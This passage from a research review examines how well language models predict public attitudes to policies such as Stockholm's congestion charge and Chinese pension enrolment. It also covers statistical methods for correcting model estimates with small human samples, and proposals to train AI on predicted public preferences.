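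Eliasson prefers an explanation from social psychology. Few people have a settled view on something as new as congestion pricing, so they base one on their views about a familiar issue, such as taxes or the environment. The campaign turned the charge into a moral question, and the broken promise made this worse. The referendum then gave the charge legitimacy, and politicians agreed to spend the revenue on a motorway bypass, which showed drivers that nobody was trying to force them off the roads. Eliasson admits that some of this is speculative. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, had put more weight on the real and perceived effects on traffic, and on people's environmental and political attitudes.

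The disagreement matters for prediction because, if the referendum and the motorway deal caused much of the change in attitudes, the same charge might have stayed unpopular without them. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. Comparing Stockholm with other cities helps a little. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) found that attitudes in Stockholm had been similar to those in two cities without a charge, and became much more favourable afterwards, even accounting for other differences between the cities. But Stockholm got the charge, the referendum and the deal together, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

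Support does not always keep rising. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a review of the first ten years, found that support increased in Stockholm but declined in Gothenburg, which introduced its charge in 2013.

### How badly people predict their own reactions

People may not know how a policy will affect them. Stockholm drivers' answers about how they would change their driving under a congestion charge implied a 5% to 10% fall in car trips, but private trips across the boundary fell by about 30%. A standard transport model was much more accurate. It predicted a 16% fall in all traffic during charging hours, and the actual fall was 20%.

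People were also poor at noticing the change afterward. With the charge in place, their reports still accounted for only about a quarter of the missing trips. They remembered their own opinions no better. In 2006, 29% of respondents intended to vote yes and reported that they had become more positive that year. When surveyed in 2007, only 13% remembered becoming more positive in 2006, although support had risen by 19 points. A researcher who wants to know how opinion changed therefore has to survey people before the policy starts.

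Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast, and they have often found that people overestimate how much, and for how long, a setback will upset them. People seem to react to new rules in a similar way. The Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) describes surveys on workplace smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits, and experiments in Britain and Germany. In the experiments, half the participants read that a measure, such as a tax on meat, was about to start, and half read that it had been in force for a year. Resistance was much stronger in the first group. The researchers' explanation is that before a change people focus on what they will lose, and once it is normal they think more about the benefits to society.

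These experiments randomly assigned the timing, so they are good evidence that timing affects attitudes, at least towards imagined policies. They didn't compare people's predicted feelings with their later ones, so they don't directly measure forecasting errors.

Opinions of a policy can change too fast for experience with it to explain the change. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes psychologist Kristin Laurin's study of San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. People surveyed on the Tuesday just after the ban began were more positive about it than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. In a later article on New York's congestion charge, the association adds that the size of the shift depends on the issue. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in Roe v. Wade,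 while the ruling on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

Language models could struggle to predict how people will respond to a policy that hasn't started, because they can learn only from coverage written before it takes effect. Before the trial of Stockholm's congestion charge, 39% of newspaper articles about the charge were negative and 3% were positive. Once the trial began, 22% were negative and 42% were positive. After the referendum, newspapers gradually lost interest.

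Eliasson also asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose a policy that voters oppose but will approve of afterwards. A model that accurately predicted later approval would make this a practical question for many more policies, but its predictions would not settle it.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have some skill at predicting causal effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 answered as a range of Americans under each condition, and the difference between the average answers was the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, making them at least as accurate as human forecasts. A later version of the paper found that the accuracy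 held for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended, but that the predicted effects were systematically too large.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found similar results in *Can large language models help predict results*. In one large study of emotions and gender, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments with weaker results, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A government that wants to know who will dislike a policy needs to predict interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a tax cut might please homeowners but not tenants.

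The most encouraging evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which gave models the plans that economists register before running an experiment. It scored the forecasts of effect sizes against results released after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were much more accurate than guessing zero or guessing the average effect found in other papers. The 3,068 effects came from only 39 papers, though, so the test is smaller than it looks. The plans also contain a lot of expert thinking about what might work and what to measure, which may have helped the models.

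Most survey experiments show people some text and immediately ask for their opinion, a task that suits language models very well. But a policy such as a congestion charge affects people for years, through their commutes, their bills and what their neighbours come to think of it.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Where no experiment exists, researchers usually check whether synthetic answers look like real ones. Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this check works in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which meant completing a task that got up to eight trees planted. Three small, older models answered as each participant, and the researchers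 scaled all outcomes from 0 to 100.

| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Models with personas only | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Models that reasoned from a psychological theory | mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |

The models with plain personas predicted individual answers nearly as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. The regressions had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers.

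Li and Ji also tried adding the real answers of six similar people to each prompt. This gave the most realistic answers of any method but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. Claude 3 Haiku's error on action rose from 8 points to 44. This happened even though the six people came from the same experimental group, so the prompts included real responses to the intervention. Most teams have to choose a prompt by how realistic its answers are, and would therefore have chosen this one.

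Realism was no better a guide to where the models could be trusted, since the correlation between the two kinds of error across countries was only 0.10.

The models' predictions are off partly because their synthetic people act on their beliefs more than real people do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the theory-based prompt raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate effect estimates overall.

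The pattern held in two more climate experiments, but other topics and stronger models could give different results. I don't think Li and Ji's findings contradict those of Hewitt and colleagues, whose correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Li and Ji would use the estimates to decide which ideas to test on people. Their result makes it harder to interpret the improvement in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 210 past experiments and report a 36% better match to the distribution of answers in new studies, which measures realism.

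### Pension enrolment in China

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that matching survey answers can't show that a model predicts decisions such as buying a heat pump or joining a pension scheme, because those decisions cost people money and answering a survey doesn't. The paper comes from a research programme run partly by a company called Artificial Societies.

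*Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on one such decision, whether flexible workers in China join a public pension. China has more than 300 million of these workers, who have no standard job. They can join a cheap scheme for residents with low benefits, or the employee scheme, which pays more but requires them to cover the whole contribution themselves. The team trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on a 2019 household survey and tested it on 2,350 workers from that survey who were left out of the training data.

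The score is built from F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted enrolments that were real) and recall (the share of real enrolments that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

score = 0.6 × F1 for enrolling + 0.4 × F1 for choosing the employee scheme

The second part counts only people who enrolled and whom the model expected to enrol. The trained model scored 0.93 out of 1 on both parts. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 56% of the workers in the survey had enrolled, so predicting that everyone enrols would give an F1 of 0.72 on the first part (precision 0.56, recall 1).

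The team also added facts about each province's pension rules to the prompts. The main one is a burden ratio, which divides the lowest permitted contribution by the largest of the worker's income, household income per person and household wealth per person. If the minimum is 500 yuan a year and that largest figure is 100,000 yuan, the ratio is 0.5%, below the 1% that the team treats as affordable for the residents' scheme. Because household wealth counts, a worker with a valuable flat and no cash would be classed as able to pay.

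| | Wrong predictions out of 2,350 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the added facts | 246 |
| Qwen 3.5 with the added facts | 698 |
| Qwen 3.5 with the added facts and training | 218 |

The facts, a mixture of policy rules and household finances, nearly halved Claude's errors, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds. The facts made no clear difference to Qwen until the team trained it, so a model also has to be able to use what it is given. Supplied facts also have to be true, since most of the models in the life satisfaction study adjusted their estimates as readily to fake research as to real research.

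Some of the accuracy probably comes from habit, because the profiles included whether people had paid into a pension before and for how long. One worker had contributed for 14 years without a break, and guessing that this person was still enrolled takes no knowledge of pension policy. On four other Chinese surveys, the trained model's average score fell to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6, a general model without that training, scored 0.94 on the pension survey and 0.77 on the other four.

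Even if a model predicted every enrolment decision correctly, a ministry would learn little about how people feel. One worker may enrol reluctantly because stopping would waste 14 years of contributions, while another may stay out resentfully because the scheme is too expensive.

The study also predicts enrolment under the rules then in force and leaves rule changes to future work. Suppose a province halves the minimum contribution. Every burden ratio there falls by half, and the model may predict more enrolment because workers with low ratios enrolled more often in 2019. But those workers also tended to be richer, which may be why they enrolled. In that case, the cut would raise enrolment by less than the model predicts.

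### Rule changes on Weibo

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about rule changes on the Chinese social network Weibo. Users can attach notes to misleading posts, and the company changed the rules for these notes five times between 2023 and 2025. In one change, it began paying people 5 to 50 yuan for each approved note. Four models and 12 people familiar with the system read each new policy and the earlier activity data. They predicted whether four measures, such as the number of notes submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same in the first two weeks and over days 29 to 90.

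The researchers determined the right answers by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with what happened, counting differences of up to 20% as no change. The questions are therefore about the policy's effect, as they should be, but the projection can't rule out that something else changed at the same time.

| | Correct answers out of 40 questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% |
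| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52% |
| Human forecasters, on average | 50% |
| Always answering "rise" | 40% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 39% |

GPT-6-Astra's lead over the people is large, but the test covered only five rule changes. The lead is about seven questions, and each rule change had eight, so the model could have gained nearly all of its lead by understanding a single change better. The human figure is also the average of 12 individual scores, and a majority vote of their answers might have scored higher.

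The models were much worse at predicting how activity would develop from day to day. For this task, they set the parameters of a simulation, which the team then adjusted using the first 10 or 30 days of real data. The simulation's forecasts for the following weeks correlated with the real daily figures at between −0.10 and 0.16. Some of that failure may be due to the simulation itself.

None of the questions were about whether users liked the new rules. Paying for notes could bring in many more of them but annoy their readers.

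### Attitudes before and after a real policy

No published test seems to compare a model's predictions with people's attitudes before and after a real policy took effect. *ChronoCulture* (2026) comes closest. It compared six models' estimates with real survey answers from the same countries in different years. The models often matched a country's attitudes at one point in time, but their estimates barely changed over time. When attitudes changed a lot, the models were better at predicting the direction of the change than its size, and the errors were largest on political and economic topics. A model with this weakness might have predicted that support in Stockholm would rise, but only from 34% to 40%.

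Other studies simulate reactions to policies without this check. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) simulated referendums on transport policy in Chicago and Houston, and compared the winners with the policies that a mathematical model rated best. But in Stockholm, a transport model predicted traffic well, while the costs and time savings that such models are based on explained little of the change in opinion. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) studies feelings directly, but calls for more human data to validate its results.

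A proper test would need policies that start after the model's training data end, surveys before and after, and similar places without the policy for comparison. Stockholm wouldn't be a suitable case, because models' training data already cover it. The test would also need a simple baseline, such as "support will rise by 20 points once people get used to it". A model that had only learned that rule could seem impressive, so the informative cases would be those like Gothenburg, where support moved in the opposite direction.

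## Correcting model estimates with a small human sample

If a model's estimates are always 30 points too high, researchers can correct them by subtracting 30. Researchers have tried to measure and remove such errors, either by testing the model on old questions with known answers or by interviewing a few hundred people about the new question. The corrected estimates are much more trustworthy than silicon samples alone, but so far using them has saved few interviews.

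### Intervals from 33 past ratings

In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) reanalysed the feeling-thermometer ratings that GPT-3.5 had produced for Bisbee and colleagues. They averaged the ratings of 11 groups separately among Democrats, Republicans and independents, which gave 33 averages, which they call tasks, for each of 2016 and 2020. When they treated GPT-3.5's 2020 answers as real ones, the usual confidence intervals contained the true average in only one of the 33 tasks (3%).

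Their correction starts from the 33 gaps in 2016, each the real average minus the model's. They sort the gaps, discard the most extreme ones, and add the lowest and highest remaining gaps to the model's 2020 estimate to get the two ends of an interval. If the model puts a group at 60 and the remaining gaps run from −20 to +8, the interval is 40 to 68. It extends further down than up because the model's 2016 estimates were usually too warm.

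If the new gap behaves like the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 34 places in the combined ranking. An interval from the second-lowest old gap to the second-highest misses the new gap only when that gap ranks among the two lowest or two highest. This happens 4 times in 34, so the interval's coverage is 88%. By the same logic, a 95% interval needs at least 39 past questions. The full method also widens the interval to allow for sampling error in the old surveys and in the model's answers.

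Tan and Zrnic aimed for 85% coverage and got 97% (32 of 33 tasks). The median interval was 29.8 points wide on the 100-point scale, so a typical one might run from 35 to 65, which covers both mild dislike and mild warmth. Coverage this far above the target suggests the intervals were wider than necessary. The 33 tasks are also weaker evidence than 33 independent tests would be, because the same respondents rated all 11 groups.

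The intervals were even less informative in a second test, which used GPT-4o's answers to estimate presidential approval in Pew surveys from 2017 to 2024, across 48 combinations of survey date and region. The corrected intervals covered the true figure every time, while the uncorrected ones never did. But for approval within the president's own party, the corrected intervals were 44 points wide on average, even though the real figures all lay between roughly 60% and 85%. A pollster could have gotten a much narrower interval from the range of past results, without using the model. Tan and Zrnic compare their method only with treating the model's answers as real, so they don't show that the model contributed anything.

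### When a new policy breaks the assumption

The method depends on task exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the old and new tasks would not change their joint probability distribution. In practice, there must be no reason to expect the model's error on the new question to differ from its errors on the old ones. That is fairly plausible when a survey repeats the same thermometer question four years later, but much less plausible when the question is about a new policy.

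In Morris's test, for example, the model did well on questions like Trump's approval, but it estimated 59% support for limiting zoning rules when the real figure was 28%. A researcher who had calibrated the method on questions like Trump's approval would have got an interval for the zoning question fairly close to 59%. The gaps between the model's estimates and the real results will also be too small on old questions if those results were in its training data, since the results of a new question can't be. And a ministry often pays for a poll because a proposal is unusual, so the questions in a general archive are a poor match for it.

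The model and prompt have to stay the same as well. Gaps measured before OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in June 2023 would not have applied to the model's answers in July.

Tan and Zrnic prove that coverage declines gradually as the assumption fails. The loss is no larger than a penalty that measures how much the new task differs from the old ones, and a researcher can reduce it by giving more weight to similar past questions. However, calculating the penalty requires the missing human answers. The guarantee is also an average over many questions. If 5% of a ministry's questions are novel, its 95% intervals could be wrong on all of them and still meet the guarantee by being right on the routine ones.

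Even when the assumption holds, the intervals are narrow only if the model's errors are similar from question to question. Tan and Zrnic simulated surveys in which the model's bias varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 past questions to learn from, the 90% intervals were 48 points wide, compared with 25 points when the standard deviation was 2.5 points.

Tan and Zrnic suggest that researchers who can interview some people about the new question calculate one interval from the interviews and another from the model, then keep the overlap. Each interval needs a confidence level above 95% for the overlap to reach 95%, which makes both intervals wider. If the researcher splits the allowed error evenly between them, 400 interviews on an evenly divided question give a margin of error of 5.6 points instead of 4.9. A model interval 30 points wide would rarely trim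 enough from the interview interval to make up for that.

### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of new interviews and doesn't require the new question to resemble old ones. In a hypothetical example, a city wants to know how many residents support a policy.

1. A model predicts the answers of 100,000 residents from facts such as their age and occupation. The average prediction is 59% support.
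2. The city interviews a random sample of 400 residents, and 31% support the policy.
3. The model predicts the answers of those same 400 people. Its average is 57%.
4. The model was therefore 26 points too high for the people in the sample. Subtracting 26 from 59 gives a corrected estimate of 33%.

The result differs from the sample's 31% because the sample happened to include slightly too few people whom the model predicts to be supporters. The model contributes only this small adjustment, since its 26-point bias cancels out.

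The method therefore needs a model that predicts differences between people, which most of the tests so far have not measured. A model that is 30 points too high for every person would work perfectly, because the 30 points can be subtracted. But predicting the correct national average for everyone would be useless, because identical predictions can't show whether the sample is unusual. Compression is a problem here mainly when it removes real differences between people.

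A poor model can make the estimate less precise than the interviews alone, so statisticians usually add a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = H + λ × (M − m)

H is the average human answer, M is the model's average for the whole population, and m is the model's average for the people interviewed. In the example, λ = 1 gives 31 + (59 − 57) = 33%, λ = 0.5 gives 32%, and λ = 0 gives 31%, the human average alone.

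Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, set out how to choose the weight. Let Y be a person's answer, f the model's prediction for that person, n the number of interviews and N the number of people for whom there is only a prediction. Then

variance of the estimate = Var(Y − λf)/n + λ²Var(f)/N.

Predictions take little compute, so N can be very large, and the last term almost disappears. The best weight is then Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the ratio already falls in that range, the variance of the estimate is Var(Y)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions. Without the model, the variance would be Var(Y)/n, so n interviews combined with the model give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) interviews alone.

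| Correlation (r) | What 400 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.4 | 476 |
| 0.6 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 |

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found an average correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, the 17 extra interviews would be worth around $75 at Verasight's price of about $4.50 each. At a correlation of 0.6, the saving would be about $1,000.

The formula assumes that the interviewed people were drawn at random from the same population as the larger group, and that the model was fixed before anyone looked at their answers. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate λ and the margin of error reliably. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) adds that the method doesn't correct for people who refuse to take part. If opponents of a policy hang up on pollsters more often than supporters do, the corrected estimate will be too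 favourable, just as an ordinary poll would be.

### How many interviews the models save

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 37 opinion questions from the 2022 US General Social Survey, using census records of 3.4 million people as the larger group. The best language model raised the effective sample size by 2.8% on average, so 1,000 interviews gave estimates as precise as 1,028 would have given without the model. An ordinary statistical model trained on earlier rounds of the survey raised it by 7.5%. On health questions, the gains were 2.6% for the language model and 12.2% for the statistical model.

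By the formula above, a gain of 2.8% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17. The correlation is probably low in large part because the census records contain age, education and income but no political views. A model can do much better when it is given someone's party, but a city doesn't have party data for all its residents.

A statistical model needs past answers to the same question, which don't exist for a new policy, so language models are more useful there. GPT-5 mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about as good as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers. But health is easier to predict from demographics than most political opinions, so a language model may save fewer interviews in a survey about a zoning rule.

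Ye and Yoganarasimhan also found small gains, using 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study and 68 from a set of digital twins. With the same number of interviews for every question, the method reduced the average squared error by 1.5% on the political questions and 3.6% on the digital-twin questions. The best weight on the model (λ) was zero for 40 of the political questions and 26 of the digital-twin questions, so the predictions didn't help on those. With λ fixed at 1, the method did no better than the interviews alone on 58 of the 68 digital-twin questions.

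Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduced the error further by using the models to decide how many interviews to assign to each question. If all questions matter equally and cost the same, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after correction, so a question with four times as much remaining variance should get twice as many interviews. This variance is unknown before the survey, so they predicted it from the wording of each question, using past surveys. This raised the reduction in squared error to 10.5% and 11.4%. Part of that gain doesn't depend on a language model, because questions on which people differ more need more interviews anyway. However, the new rule also beat one based only on how much people differ.

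Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a much bigger success in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They used small models and 100 human answers to estimate Americans' average calorie intake, how people's living standards compare with their parents', and their rating of the Supreme Court's impartiality. The uncorrected estimates were off by an average of 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method, and the tuned correction reduced this error to 3% to 5%.

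Nearly all of that improvement comes from the 100 people. Adding a model raised the effective sample size by only 1% to 7% on average, so interviewing 101 to 107 people without a model would have been about as precise. Gligorić's illustration, in which 100 people give the precision of 115, is close to the best result in the study. With λ fixed at 1, the models made the estimates less precise, and 100 interviews gave only the precision of 57 to 68 interviews without a model.

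### Fine-tuning on past surveys

Developers can also try to make the model more accurate by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on real survey answers. SubPOP, a dataset built for this purpose, contains 3,229 questions from Pew's panel and the distribution of answers in 22 groups. The training adjusts the model until the probability it gives each answer is close to the share of the group that chose that answer.

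*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models Kolluri and colleagues trained on 2.9 million answers had 26% to 30% less error than GPT-4o on experiments left out of training. Other researchers report that models trained on national survey results also improved on new questions and new countries.

The gains from fine-tuning don't always carry over to new kinds of question. Krsteski and colleagues included a model trained on SubPOP because earlier work had shown that it generalised to unseen surveys and groups. On their two opinion questions, its uncorrected estimates were off by 45% and 33%, compared with 48% and 31% for models given only demographics. On a question about calories, which was nothing like its training questions, it was off by 181%. Three questions are too few to establish how well fine-tuning works, but the calorie result shows why fine-tuned models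 need checking on each new kind of question.

Someone with a small budget for interviews has to decide how many to use for training the model and how many for correcting its estimates. The same answers can't be used for both. If a model has memorised the answers of 100 people, its measured error on those answers will be close to zero even if it is badly wrong about everyone else. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of the interviews for correction.

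Choi and colleagues tested both uses with a pilot sample of 74 South Koreans, who had rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The real average rating for false claims was 2.04. One simple prompt gave 1.77, and correction brought this closer, to 2.12. Another prompt had already come within 0.02 of the real average, and correction moved it further away, to 2.11. The corrected estimates were all nearly the same because they mostly reflected the pilot, which had its own sampling error.

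Fine-tuning on the pilot helped more with individual predictions, at least in one form. The correlation between real and predicted ability to tell true claims from false ones was 0.31 for the best prompt without training. It fell to 0.17 with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 0.37 when the researchers added a component that chooses directly among the possible answers. Even this version was less accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

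### Corrections learned from other questions

In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate network to correct its answers. For each question, the network receives 50 answers that GPT-4o gave as different personas, along with a numerical summary of the question's wording. It learns from questions with known results and then predicts the average human answer to new ones. On 385 Pew opinion questions, with a fifth held back for testing, the average errors were as follows:

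| Method | Average error, in steps on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, uncorrected | 0.62 |
| Network with the wording only | 0.47 |
| Network with the wording and GPT-4o's average answer | 0.36 |
| Network with the wording and all 50 answers | 0.31 |

Halving the error on questions outside the training set is a much larger gain than any of the sampling methods achieved, and it takes no new interviews. But the wording alone, without GPT-4o's answers, was enough for about half of the improvement. The network may have learned, for example, that people tend to choose similar answers on questions about the same subject.

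The test questions may also have been too similar to the training ones. Pew often asks several questions with nearly the same wording, and Jiang and Liu split the questions at random, so some from the same series could be in the training set and others in the test set. Ye and Yoganarasimhan kept similar questions together in their digital-twin test to prevent this. A new kind of policy would have no closely related questions in the archive, so the error could be considerably larger.

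The comparison with fine-tuning isn't very fair either, because Qwen3-8B is much smaller than GPT-4o and had only about 300 questions to learn from. The correction also depends on the quality of the answers it starts from. With a small Mistral model in place of GPT-4o, the error was 0.44, hardly better than using the wording alone.

For individual answers, the language models contributed even less. The network alone reduced the error from 0.89 to 0.69, and adding answers from eight models reduced it to 0.65. The test left out random pairs of people and questions, so the network had usually seen other answers from the same person. It doesn't show how well the correction would work for a group missing from the training data.

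Unlike prediction-powered inference, this approach gives a single prediction with no guaranteed margin of error. A researcher would need new interviews, or an assumption like task exchangeability, to know how far to trust the prediction on a particular question.

### How many people each group needs

A correction that makes the estimate for the whole population accurate can still leave the estimate for every group wrong. In the invented example near the start of this report, the model's errors for groups A and B cancelled out, so the correction would be zero and both group estimates would stay 15 points off. To correct the group estimates, a researcher has to measure the model's error separately in each group.

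To improve an estimate for one group, the model's predictions also have to correlate with people's answers within that group. Suppose half the population are Democrats, 90% of whom support a policy, and half are Republicans, 10% of whom do. A model that predicts these two rates exactly has a correlation of 0.8 with people's answers, so combining it with 400 interviews gives an overall estimate as precise as 1,111 interviews alone. Within each party, however, the model gives everyone the same prediction, so the correlation is zero and the model adds no precision to an estimate from 200 interviews with Democrats. Pollsters who know how many people belong to each party could get the same gain in the overall estimate by weighting their sample by party, without a language model.

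The table shows roughly how many people a researcher has to interview in each group for a 95% margin of error, assuming opinion is evenly divided and the model can make predictions for a very large number of people in the group.

| Margin of error | Interviews only | With a model, r = 0.2 | With a model, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 92 | 61 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 369 | 246 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 1,024 | 683 |

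These numbers apply to each group separately, so ten non-overlapping groups at ±5 points need about 3,840 interviews, or 3,690 with a model whose correlation is 0.2. Small groups require the most interviews when people are sampled at random. Shor and colleagues had 121 Black Republicans among 17,673 respondents. At that rate, reaching 384 would take about 56,000 interviews, and the model would reduce that only to about 54,000. Deliberately recruiting more people from the group would reduce it far more. Comparing two groups requires more people in each, because both estimates contain error. Estimating the difference to within ±5 points takes about 768 people per group.

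Krsteski and colleagues report that 100 human answers were enough to bring estimates for subpopulations within 5% of the truth. This is a relative error in an average score, so on the Supreme Court question, where the average was 3.57 on a four-point scale, it amounts to 0.18 points. For the share of a group that supports a policy, 100 people still leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With very few people, even that margin becomes unreliable, and Wei and Zhu warn that corrections can be unstable. For example, a pilot of 74 people would include about seven from a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

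## Predicted public preferences as a training target for AI

AI developers can use a model's estimate of public preferences as a training target, which is the pattern of answers or scores that they train a system to match or maximise. This lets them skip the check a pollster makes when correcting a model's estimate, which is to look at the result before anyone acts on it. The approach is tempting because training a chatbot takes judgements on far more possible answers than any panel of people could give. Three proposals from 2022 to 2025 used predicted judgements to fill this gap, each with less input from real people than the one before.

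### Predicting what a small group will agree on

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a language model to write statements that people who disagree could all accept (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, 2022). They recruited 3,211 people in Britain and sorted them into 746 small groups. Each member typed a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The language model wrote 16 candidate statements based on these opinions. A second model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, and the system picked the candidate with the best combined score. Finally, the members rated that statement from 1 to 7.

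The second model is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate something new. It read the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and returned a score for how much that person would favor the statement. For training, each participant rated six statements, which gave up to 15 pairs, and the model learned to predict which statement in a pair the participant had rated higher. The model in effect builds a digital twin of each person from a single paragraph, but that paragraph gives the person's own view on the question, which is much more informative than their age or income.

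To combine the scores, the team used a family of formulas from welfare economics. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of n people, then

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much extra weight goes to the people who agree least. At α = 0, W is the plain average. At α = 1, W is the nth root of the product of the scores, which ranks options the same way as the sum of logarithms in the life satisfaction example. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score. In this invented example, three people consider two statements.

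| | Predicted agreement | α = 0 (average) | α = 1 (root of the product) | α → ∞ (lowest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 7, 7, 2 | 5.33 | 4.61 | 2 |
| Statement Y | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

X wins under the plain average and Y wins under the other two rules, with the winner changing at about α = 0.5. The choice of α also determines which prediction errors matter. If the reward model predicted the third person's agreement with X as 6 instead of 2, that one error would make X win under the lowest-score rule, but it would raise X's plain average by only 1.33 points.

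In the main tests, Bakker and colleagues used the plain average, and groups preferred the chosen statements to those of ordinary prompted models more than 70% of the time. Members preferred the best of the system's statements to the best opinion from another member 65% of the time, or about 60% on subjects absent from the training questions. This comparison favors the system, because the members had been giving their own views and weren't looking for common ground. In 41% of the discussions where people started on opposite sides, everyone agreed at least somewhat with at least one statement.

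The predictions explain only part of the system's success. A version that wrote one statement and skipped the selection step did nearly as well. In the team's regression, training the model on statements that people had rated as high quality improved agreement about three times as much as selecting statements by predicted welfare did. The choice of welfare formula made no reliable difference to either the average rating or the lowest one. The team suggests that choosing by the average already helps dissenters. Another possibility is that the 16 candidates were often so similar that the formulas selected the same one.

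The statements depended on what the members had written. When the researchers left out one or two people's opinions without telling them, those people's agreement with the statements was 0.47 points lower, but their ratings of the writing quality barely differed.

Agreement with a statement can hide disagreement about policy. In the paper's speed limit example, one of three participants wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The model's consensus statement was that current limits are appropriate, with stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speed on pollution. It included some of that person's reasons but not the call for lower limits. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous when it isn't.

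### Leike's simulated panels

Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, called the DeepMind study a first step and suggested going much further. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time but wrote in a personal capacity, was concerned with value questions, on which reasonable people with the same information disagree because they care about different things. One example is how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. Technology companies were mostly settling such questions on their own.

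The proposal has four steps.

1. Collect value questions, starting with difficult requests to chatbots.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them in small groups, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
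4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and combine their conclusions into an answer.

Leike argues for simulation because it is cheaper and faster than consulting real people. A reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while training may need answers to millions of questions. Leike estimated that a dollar spent on the chatbot model of the day would buy dozens of hours' worth of simulated discussion. The public could write a set of principles for an AI system, but it could not judge every example that a developer uses to train the system to follow those principles.

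Leike wanted the simulation to supplement real panels as a cheap approximation, and insisted that people should always take part in important decisions. One use he suggested was a button beside each chatbot answer for users who object to it. The button would start a simulated panel on whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the whole discussion or join in, and if the panel sided with the user, the case could go to a human reviewer.

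In the post, Leike considered three ways to measure success. The usual training score, which checks how well a model predicts the participants' next words, is weak evidence that it has captured their values. Participants could instead rate how well the model represents them. The best measure would be how often simulated panels reach the same decisions as real ones, but it is also the most expensive because it requires real panels. Leike wanted developers to keep making this comparison while the system was in use, so that they would notice if the simulation began to diverge from real panels.

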